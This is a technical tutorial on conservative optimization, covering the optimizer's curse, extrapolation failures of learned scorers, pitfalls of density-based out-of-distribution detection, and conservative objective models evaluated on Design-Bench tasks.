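# Conservative optimization: keeping search close to the data a learned scorer was trained on

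## Why search against a learned scorer fails far from its data

Conservative optimization is a group of methods for searching with a learned model while staying close to the examples it was trained on. People usually start with a fixed dataset of candidates and their measured values, such as past aircraft designs with their test results, treatments with the patients' outcomes, or a chatbot's answers with the ratings people gave them. They fit a model to the dataset so that it predicts a value for any candidate, then search for the candidate with the highest prediction. Nobody can measure a new candidate's real value during the search, because that would mean building the aircraft or treating the patient, so the first real test comes after a candidate has been chosen.

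The scorer is the fitted model, and the true objective is the quantity it is meant to predict. The support of the data is the set of candidates with probability above zero under the data distribution, which in practice means the region the data covers well. A candidate is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. Exploitation means finding candidates that score high because the scorer is wrong about them. It requires no intent, since an ordinary hill-climbing routine does it.

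*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure in two steps. The first fits a scorer f̂ to pairs (x, y) of designs and values by minimizing the squared difference between f̂(x) and y. The second starts from some design and repeatedly updates it by x ← x + η∇f̂(x), where ∇f̂ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest and η is the step size. Nothing in the second step keeps x close to the data. Valid designs often occupy only a thin region of a high-dimensional space, so the search can easily leave that region, and any overestimate outside it draws the search further away.

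The scorer can be a regression model that predicts a property of a molecule, a value function (a prediction of the total reward that will follow an action), a reward model trained on human ratings, or a concept read out of a larger model. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the last kind, in which an AI system that has learned a model of the world must get a sandwich into a room. A person puts a real sandwich there, and the system's representation of that situation, compressed to a short list of numbers, becomes the goal. Other situations score higher the closer their numbers are to the goal's. But a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, with a rock of the right weight on the scale, might score just as well as a real sandwich unless the compression happens to preserve the difference.

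### The optimizer's curse

Even if the scorer had no systematic error, the candidate it ranks highest would tend to be worse than predicted. Suppose that every prediction equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The candidate with the highest prediction is then likely to be one whose error happened to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

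Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in a few lines in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the candidate with the highest prediction, and the best candidate is the one with the highest true value. The winner's prediction is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true value is no higher, so its prediction overshoots its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's does. The best candidate is the same whatever the prediction errors are, so its overshoot averages zero, and the winner's must average zero or more.

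The overshoot grows slowly with the number of candidates. With equally good candidates and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, Smith and Winkler's examples, as Ben-Haim reproduces them, give an expected disappointment of 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, show that the largest of N such errors averages about (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which is 2.5 for a hundred candidates, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this average overshoot the "selection tax" and prove that, for errors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, it never exceeds 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the spread of the errors.

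Two things reduce the expected disappointment. When the candidates' true values differ, the best one tends to be chosen for its value rather than for a favorable error. With three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and with three standard deviations between them it falls to 0.07. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54; Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.) Positive correlation between the errors also helps, since an error that raises all predictions together does not affect which candidate ranks first. A single scorer's predictions for near-identical candidates share most of their error, so a thousand near-copies of one molecule are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent draws.

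When all candidates are equally good, as in the example, the optimizer's curse makes the forecast inaccurate but does not lead to a worse choice. It can lead to a worse choice when the errors differ in size, because a poorly measured mediocre candidate may then beat a well measured good one. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good candidates generally are, which pulls uncertain estimates down the most, and then choose. If all candidates share the same prior and the same Gaussian error, this makes the forecast less optimistic but does not change the ranking. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that somebody has to supply those probability distributions.

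### A line fitted on [0, 1]

A scorer can be accurate within the range of its training data but inaccurate outside it, as a small example shows. Let the true objective be f(x) = x − x²/4, which rises to a maximum of 1 at x = 2 and then falls. The training data are noiseless and spread uniformly over [0, 1]. The least-squares straight line through them is 0.75x + 0.04. Within [0, 1], this line is never off by more than about 0.04 and explains over 99% of the variance.

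The line rises for ever, so a search always picks the right-hand end of whatever range it may use:

| Range of the search | Point chosen | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| [0, 2] | 2 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| [0, 3] | 3 | 2.29 | 0.75 |
| [0, 4] | 4 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| [0, 10] | 10 | 7.54 | −15.00 |

Searching [0, 10] selects the worst point in the whole range, where the error is more than 500 times the largest error inside the data range. Confining the search to [0, 1] avoids this but gives up 0.25 compared with the real optimum at x = 2. Every conservative method should be judged on both how much exploitation it prevents and how much real improvement it gives up. We can calculate both exactly here because we know the true function. Someone with only the data from [0, 1] and the fitted line couldn't tell that 2 is the best place to stop, that 3 is no better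 than 1, or that 10 is far worse.

Accuracy on held-out examples doesn't reveal this error, because those examples also come from [0, 1]. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that for any R² below 1, there is a scorer with at least that R² that ranks the worst available candidate first. More data from [0, 1] doesn't help either. It reduces random error, and with it the optimizer's curse, but only estimates the same line more precisely. The error here also grows without limit as the square of the distance, whereas the optimizer's curse grows like the square root of a logarithm.

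Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) draw the same distinction in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. In the "regressional" variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. In the "extremal" variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In one of their examples, which is close to the fitted line, a low-degree polynomial looks adequate because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, but selection then moves to where those terms are large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the first as the easiest to beat, by Bayesian correction, and the second as harder to anticipate.

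Selection among noisy predictions is a mild problem only if very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough (a long tail), pushing the measure up can harm the goal, while a thinner tail may only make further pushing useless. Still, conservative methods mainly address the second cause, systematic error outside the data. A penalty for uncertainty can also reduce the optimizer's curse when it falls hardest on the noisiest predictions, but a rule that keeps the search inside [0, 1] doesn't address noise among the candidates in that range.

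### Whether a better scorer would avoid the problem

A quadratic fitted to the same noiseless data, instead of a line, would recover f exactly and find x = 2. This is the best argument for building knowledge of the problem into the scorer, but it depends on knowing the right form in advance. Even a form that is right for the data can fail beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases where the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. No fit to data from below the boundary could reveal the change.

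Flexible neural networks can also fail outside their training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It proves that the predictions of such a network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, with a deviation in slope that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width under an idealized form of training. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted them with an R² above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

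In the example, a network could follow the curve closely up to x = 1, where the curve's slope is 0.5. If the network then continued at that slope, it would predict about 5.25 at x = 10. This overestimate is smaller than the fitted line's, but the search would still end at the same very bad point.

Xu and colleagues prove an exception: the network learns the true function everywhere when that function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. They also found that networks with other kinds of unit extrapolated well when the unit resembled the target function, as with tanh units and a tanh target. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against overstating the theorem, which concerns ReLU networks and what gradient descent converges to, not what the architecture could represent. Even with these limits, the result matters for search, because a common type of scorer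 by default gives high scores far from the data whenever it slopes upward at the data's edge.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU classifiers are also almost always highly confident far from their training data. High confidence is therefore no evidence that a candidate is close to the training data.

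### Where the problem came up

Researchers in several fields met this problem more or less separately. The optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the problem appears when the program must learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes this task as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the log has to do something the log does not contain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two difficulties that match the two causes above. The standard training target uses the highest-valued next action, which favours actions the value function overestimates, and that action may also lie outside the dataset. The error then spreads to earlier steps, because the value of each step depends on the value of the next.

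Offline design, also called offline model-based optimization, applies this kind of search to proteins, materials and robot bodies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call the failure "objective hacking". Ma and Zhao point to a prominent case in materials science where predictions outpaced measurement. A campaign screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability, and an automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds. Independent researchers re-examined the results and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. Part of the problem was a failure to check the products properly, so the case is weaker evidence about extrapolation than about the risk of trusting top-ranked candidates.

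Taylor and colleagues proposed research on "conservative concepts" as part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Their example is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, so the system can make nothing. They wanted a rule between these two, which would lead the system to make fairly average screwdrivers.

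Taylor and colleagues also explained why the obvious remedies are inadequate. A classifier's negative examples rarely include the odd edge cases that a search will find, and adding some of them to the training set leaves others out. Requiring products that no critic could tell from the originals may be too strict, since the system might not have the exact shades of paint. A model that compresses objects to their important features could miss some of those features. One suggestion was to count as screwdrivers only the objects that the training data classifies unambiguously. The proposal came without experiments, and Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative concept" names one natural thing. But it makes clear why the boundary is hard to set, and current methods face the same difficulty. If the boundary is too loose, the system can produce a tiny screwdriver, and if it is too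 strict, the system can't produce a screwdriver at all.

### The families of method

Some methods, such as that of Trabucco and colleagues, train the scorer itself to give low scores to unfamiliar candidates. Others keep an ordinary scorer and subtract a penalty for uncertainty, often measured by how much several scorers trained for the same task (an ensemble) disagree. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists versions of both approaches for learning from logged behaviour, along with a more direct approach that keeps the new policy close to the policy that produced the log.

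The remaining families of methods keep the search near a reference distribution, which can be the data distribution, a policy or a generative model. Developers of language models commonly penalize the new policy for its KL divergence from a reference policy, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. A quantilizer, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions under a reference distribution instead of taking the best one. Designers of molecules and images can search the latent space of a generative model, which contains the codes that its decoder turns into candidates. With diffusion models, which produce a candidate by removing noise step by step, they can steer each step towards higher scores, or fine-tune the model on the score while limiting its drift from the original.

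Each of these needs some way to judge which candidates are unfamiliar, and a setting for how strictly to treat them. Part of the advice reverses if new measurements become affordable. Kim and colleagues note that an online search seeks out uncertain candidates in order to measure them, whereas an offline search tends to avoid them because no measurement will follow.

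## Deciding what counts as in distribution

The way people choose to describe candidates affects which ones a conservative method treats as unfamiliar. Suppose a dataset contains square solar panels with side lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. The probability density over side length (the probability per metre) is 1 everywhere in that range, so a panel with a side of 0.01 m has the same density as one with a side of 0.9 m.

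We can also describe the same panels by their area, y = x². Panels whose side lengths span a small interval dx have areas that span 2x dx, so the density in terms of area is 1/(2x). This is 50 for the small panel and about 0.56 for the large one. The small panel now has 90 times the density of the large one, although the dataset is the same. A search that added the logarithm of the density to each candidate's score would add the same amount to both panels if it used side length, but ln 90, or about 4.5, more to the small panel if it used area.

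Relabelling each candidate x as f(x) divides its density by the factor by which f stretches volume around x. This general rule is called the change-of-variables formula.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

The panels' densities were exact, so better estimation would not have helped. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) generalize this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on an invertible relabelling, because such a relabelling loses no information. They then show how badly density violates this principle. Let s(x) be any continuous function that stays above some fixed positive number. If we leave all coordinates but the last unchanged and stretch the last one at each point by the factor p(x)/s(x), where p is the original density, then by the change-of-variables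 formula the new density is exactly s(x). Relabelling the data can therefore produce any ranking of candidates that such a function can express, including the reverse of the original ranking.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a continuous relabelling can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

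Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose such contorted descriptions on purpose, but they point out that cameras, file formats and resizing all transform the data in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detector's success at telling small photographs of objects from larger photographs of faces depended on how the images were resized. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar example gets a more familiar rating than a random outlier, with 0.5 meaning chance. The AUROC was 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the small images, which blurred them, and 0.502 when they shrank the large ones instead.

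Density can identify anomalies if one adds an assumption about where the anomalies are. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that density is the best possible detector when outliers are spread uniformly over the chosen description. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to make the assumption explicit by dividing the data's density by that of a "background" distribution of expected outliers. Changing the description rescales both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The choice of background is still arbitrary, but it is stated openly and can be debated. With a background of panels whose sides are evenly spread, the ratio is 1 for both panels, whether one works with sides or areas. With a background of panels whose areas are evenly spread, it is 50 for the small panel and 0.56 for the large one, again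 under either description.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that without some such assumption, no method can guarantee better results than chance. They disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about what goes wrong in practice, and the answer depends on whether outliers lie outside the support. If they lie strictly outside it, their density is zero, and no relabelling can make it positive. A perfect model would then catch them all, so failures must come from poor estimation, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. The strict definition of support is of little use for a search, since a finite dataset can't show where the density is exactly zero. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*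 (2026) adds that prediction also becomes difficult in thinly sampled regions inside the support, so what counts as extrapolation depends on the data at hand.

### High density and typical examples

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be unlike any sample from the distribution. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between radii of 29.5 and 33.7. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the distance is close to √1000, or 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times higher than on the shell, but probability is density multiplied by volume, and there is so little volume near the origin that samples practically never fall there. For the same reason, a search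 box drawn around the origin of a latent space can miss the shell altogether.

Real image models behave similarly. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers diffusion models towards high density. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures with higher densities than the images from ordinary sampling, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density. A search that rewards density without limit would therefore move away from realistic images towards higher density, whereas people usually worry about search drifting towards low density.

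A typicality test corrects for this by accepting only candidates whose log density is close to the average for the data, which rules out very high values as well as very low ones. In the Gaussian example, the origin fails because its log density is 22 standard deviations above the average. But the test checks only log density, so it accepts the point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zero in the other 999. That point lies on the shell, although a value of 31.6 in any single coordinate is essentially impossible. Typicality also depends on how the data are described, because Le Lan and Dinh's swaps exchange typical and atypical points just as they exchange dense and sparse ones.

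### The house-number paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure of density as a test of what is in distribution, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns simple noise into images with an invertible function, so the change-of-variables formula gives its exact densities. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The difference is about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. Other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. A model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

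Later results count against the explanation Nalisnick and colleagues suggested, that the house numbers sit inside the CIFAR-10 data, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods separated the two datasets perfectly. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added very faint noise to the house numbers. This completely reversed the ranking, although it raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

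*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give such images high density and still never generate them. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways, so the density around them can be high in a region with so little volume that it holds almost no probability. In the paper's toy example, the main cluster of data is broad in two directions and thin in a third, while a second cluster is broad in only one. If the second cluster holds one millionth of the probability, and the thin directions are ten million times narrower than the broad ones, its peak density is still ten times the main cluster's. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat a candidate as familiar only if the model gives it high density and that density extends in enough directions around it.

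Lu and colleagues found that the preference for simple images extends well beyond this pair of datasets. Within CIFAR-10 itself, five different kinds of model ranked smooth, uncluttered images above busy ones. When they retrained Glow on only the image to which the original model had given the lowest density, its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the original ranking. For another of the models, PixelCNN++, the correlation after the same kind of retraining was only 0.13. The image encoder DINOv2 did not show the preference on CIFAR-10 but did on larger images. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open. For a conservative search, the result means that an image model's density partly measures simplicity, even when the training data contain few simple images.

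The problem may be much smaller for candidates described by a short list of numbers. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's likelihood as an anomaly score on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. It had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods compared, 0.86. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions than images, and to correlations between columns being weaker than those between neighbouring pixels. Someone searching over thirty properties of an alloy has more reason to trust density than someone searching over images, although these tests used recorded anomalies and not candidates that a search had picked.

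### Whether new points fall inside the convex hull

A simpler measure of familiarity, which avoids densities, is whether a candidate lies inside the dataset's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. But Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claim in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie inside the hull, even when they come from the same distribution as the data.

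A short calculation with 1,000 training points and 1,000 independent coordinates supports them. In any one coordinate, a new point has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new maximum or minimum, which would put it outside the hull. The chance that it sets no such record in any coordinate is (1 − 2/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, so at least 86% of new points fall outside. The true share is higher, since a point can be outside the hull without setting a record. For points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball, according to the theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite, around 2^(d/2)/d samples are needed for new points to fall inside the hull, or about 11 trillion for d = 100.

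Real data have more structure than this, but the share still falls quickly as features are added. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a pretrained image network computes. The hull of the CIFAR training images contained 92% of the test images with 10 features, 21% with 20, and almost none with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the activity of a network's last hidden layer effectively varies in only a few dimensions. After compressing it to those dimensions, he found most test points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the descriptions they used but can fail for a more compact one. Both papers conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to prediction accuracy.

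For a conservative search, the convex hull is too strict in high dimensions, because it would rule out most genuine new examples along with the bad ones. It can also be too loose. In an example from Just and Ghosal, a ball in the hole of a ring lies inside the ring's hull, even though none of the ring's points are there.

### Comparing the practical measures

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
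|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Candidates in sparse regions | Simple candidates with very high density | A generative model that can compute densities |
| Typicality test | Unusually high density as well as low | Odd candidates whose density happens to be average | The same model and the average log density of the data |
| Likelihood ratio | Candidates that the background explains better than the data do | Outliers unlike the assumed background | A second model and a guess about the outliers |
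| Distance in a learned feature space | Changes in properties that the features encode | Changes that the features ignore | A trained encoder and a record of the training data's features |
| Reconstruction error | Structure that a compressing network can't rebuild | Simple candidates that it rebuilds well without having seen their kind | An autoencoder and one pass per candidate |

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as its background model. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods that train a network on artificial outliers, made by perturbing the real data, fail on some datasets. Another popular version replaces the background model with the image's compressed file size. Lu and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to Glow, and the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with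 simplicity.

Learned features remove much irrelevant detail, but they can also remove the detail that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then used distance in its feature space to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. In the harder tests, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar images and outliers couldn't fully separate them, which sets a limit for every method that uses those features. This limit rose only slowly with model size. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of outliers made detection of others worse.

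Modelling density in feature space instead of pixel space is a reasonable compromise. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports results comparable to the best methods, but poor results with convolutional encoders. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several encoders because different encoders detect different kinds of change. Using several encoders takes more computation, and someone must still choose them.

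Another common signal, disagreement within an ensemble of scorers, measures uncertainty about the prediction and not unfamiliarity as such.

### When the search exploits the detector

All of these tests use outliers that somebody collected without regard to the detector. A search is a harder test. Suppose that it maximizes the score minus a penalty, ŝ(x) − λu(x), where u(x) is the detector's estimate of unfamiliarity and λ sets its weight. The search then favors candidates whose scores are too high or whose penalties are too low. If the detector catches 99% of bad candidates and the search tries a million of them, 10,000 get through, and the search picks the one with the highest score. A search that can follow gradients doesn't have to find such candidates by chance, because the gradient of the combined formula leads it towards them.

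The detector is usually a neural network fitted to the same data as the scorer. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that the reasons to distrust a predictive network far from its data apply equally to a generative one. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes searches for outliers that detectors accept. Detectors were very unlikely to withstand small, targeted pixel changes unless they had been trained on such attacks.

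A detector can measure a candidate's distance to the nearest training example in fixed, hand-chosen coordinates. The search then has no learned function in the detector to exploit, but the coordinates may omit something important. If the coordinates come from a learned encoder, the search can look for a bad candidate whose features match those of a good one. Adding a detector still makes exploitation harder, because a candidate has to pass both the detector and the scorer. It helps most when the two make different mistakes, which is a reason not to build both on the same features.

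### Choosing a description

A familiarity measure is meant to show where the scorer can be trusted, which suggests describing candidates so that those close together have similar true values. Formally, |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·d(a, b), where f is the true objective, d is the distance and L is a constant, the smaller the better. A measured example then limits how bad its neighbours can be. The right description depends on the objective as well as on the data. If the value of a square solar panel is its power output, which is proportional to its area, then equal steps in area change the value equally. A one-millimetre step in side length changes it about 90 times as much for a 0.9 m panel as for a 0.01 m panel, so area is the better description. If the objective is the cost of the frame, which depends on the length of the sides, side length is better.

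The objective f(x) = x − x²/4 from the earlier example shows how far such a limit can be trusted. Its steepest slope on [0, 1] is 1, and its value at the edge of the data is 0.75. With L = 1, the true value at x = 2 must lie between −0.25 and 1.75, and it is 1.00. The lower limit holds as far as x = 7. At x = 10 the lower limit is −8.25 but the true value is −15, because the function has become steeper than it was anywhere in the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that certain very smooth functions can be predicted accurately well outside the training range, and that how far depends on how smooth the function is. A familiarity measure that ignores the objective will be too strict for some objectives and too loose for others.

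Held-out data can be used to compare descriptions. For each held-out candidate, one finds the nearest training example under each description and compares the two measured values. Under a good description, close pairs differ in value by little more than the measurement noise, and the differences grow with distance. The encoder must not have been trained on these measured values, or the description will look better than it is.

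A random held-out set covers the same region as the training data, so a second test should leave out whole regions, such as one family of molecules or all the candidates with the highest values. One then fits the scorer to the rest and checks whether its errors grow with the proposed distance. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses a simple version of this design, training on inputs between 0 and 1 and testing on inputs from 0 to 1, 0.8 to 1.5, and 1.3 to 2.0. If errors in the omitted regions are large even at small distances, the description leaves out something that affects the true value, and a search could exploit the omission. If errors stay small at large distances, a penalty based on that distance would rule out good candidates for no benefit.

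## Training the scorer to rate unfamiliar candidates low

A penalty based on density or distance requires someone to decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar. Trabucco and colleagues avoid that decision by repeatedly running the search on the unfinished scorer during training, then training the scorer to give lower scores to the candidates the search found. They call the result a conservative objective model, or COM. The method builds on conservative Q-learning, which applies a similar penalty to value functions in reinforcement learning.

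### The training procedure

Each training step begins with designs from the dataset. From each design, the method takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current scorer f̂, which leads to a design that f̂ rates higher, often wrongly. It then adjusts f̂ to reduce this loss:

½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean score of the designs found − mean score of the data)

The first term keeps the scorer accurate on measured designs. The second lowers the scores of the designs that the ascent found and raises the scores of designs in the data. Without that increase, the penalty would also lower the scores of familiar designs. Since f̂ changes at every training step, the next ascent can find different overrated designs, and training lowers their scores too.

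After training, the method starts from the best measured designs and takes 50 steps of ascent on the scorer. It uses the same number of steps as in training because training lowers scores only for designs that 50 steps of ascent reach. A longer search could enter a region where training hasn't corrected the scorer.

If α is too small, the search can still exploit the scorer, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data. The right value also depends on the scale of the objective. Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on the difference between the two mean scores and let training adjust α as the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint. α rises while the difference exceeds τ and falls while it is below τ. They rescale all measured values to a standard deviation of 1, which lets them use τ = 0.5 for every continuous task and τ = 2.0 for every discrete one. In their tests, larger values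 of τ made the search more stable, which is surprising because a larger τ is a looser limit.

### A conservative version of the fitted line

The straight line fitted to x − x²/4 on [0, 1] illustrates the effect of this training. In this example, every search takes 50 steps with a step size of 0.08. The gradient of a line with slope b is b everywhere, so a search moves 50 × 0.08 × b = 4b to the right, and the score rises by 4b². Limiting this rise to τ (here in the objective's own units) requires a slope of at most √τ/2. The line still passes through the mean of the data, and the final search starts from the best measured point, x = 1, where the true value is 0.75.

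| Limit τ | Slope | Search ends at | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

A limit of 0.25 happens to lead to the true optimum. A limit of 1.00 gives no improvement over the starting point, and a limit of 0.04 falls 0.09 short of the optimum. As before, the data alone don't show where to stop.

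The conservative line still rises forever, but it is flatter, so the same number of steps covers less distance. With τ = 0.25, another 50 steps would take the search to x = 3, where the line predicts 1.04 and the true value is 0.75. After 450 steps in total, it would reach x = 10, where the true value is −15. Flattening the line also reduces the variance it explains in the data from 99% to 55%. A neural network's predictions can bend at the edge of the data, so it doesn't have to lose as much accuracy.

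### What the lower bound guarantees

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the designs reached by the training searches score no higher than their true values, on average over the starting points. The proof assumes limits on how steep the true objective and the scorer can be, with the scorer's limit sufficiently higher. It also assumes the network is wide enough that its output changes almost linearly with its weights during training, and it adds random noise to the ascent so that every design has some chance of being reached.

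A scorer that doesn't overestimate on average across starting points can still overestimate where the final search ends. In the example, a limit of τ = 0.49 gives a slope of 0.35. The training searches then end at points with an average score of 0.91 and an average true value of 0.98, so the bound holds. But the final search starts from the best point, x = 1, and ends at x = 2.4, where the line predicts 1.08 and the true value is 0.96.

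The guarantee includes an additional offset for the design that the final search chooses. This offset depends on the scorer's steepness and on how far that design lies from those the training searches reached. Far from the data, the offset can be so large that the guarantee means little. A lower bound also doesn't ensure that the scorer ranks unfamiliar designs well. A scorer that gave all of them extremely low scores would satisfy the bound, but the search would never leave the data.

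### Results on seven design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of offline design problems. Two tasks involve designing the body shapes of walking robots (Ant and D'Kitty), one involves choosing the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, and one involves choosing the composition of superconductors. The other three involve designing proteins and DNA sequences. The benchmark hides the best measured designs from the methods on every task except the hopping one. Each method proposes 128 designs, which the benchmark evaluates with a simulator, a table of measurements or a model fitted to more data. The main result is the value of the best of the 128, averaged over 8 trials.

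COMs averaged 0.985 across the tasks, on a scale where 1 is the best value in the full dataset. The next best method, gradient ascent on the mean prediction of an ensemble, averaged 0.852. Gradient ascent on a single ordinary scorer averaged 0.750. Roughly half of COMs' lead over the ensemble comes from the hopping task, where they scored about 1.3 times the ensemble's 1.586. COMs were best or within one standard deviation of the best on four tasks, the same number as MINs, a method that generates designs for a requested value.

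Plain gradient ascent failed badly on Ant, where the best of its 128 designs scored 0.293, although the training data already contained a design worth 0.565. But it beat COMs on TF Bind 8, a task about short DNA sequences, by 0.977 to 0.945. That difference is about the size of the variation between trials. The medians of the 128 designs show the pattern more clearly:

| Task | Best training example | Median, plain ascent | Median, COMs |
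|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR (DNA) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

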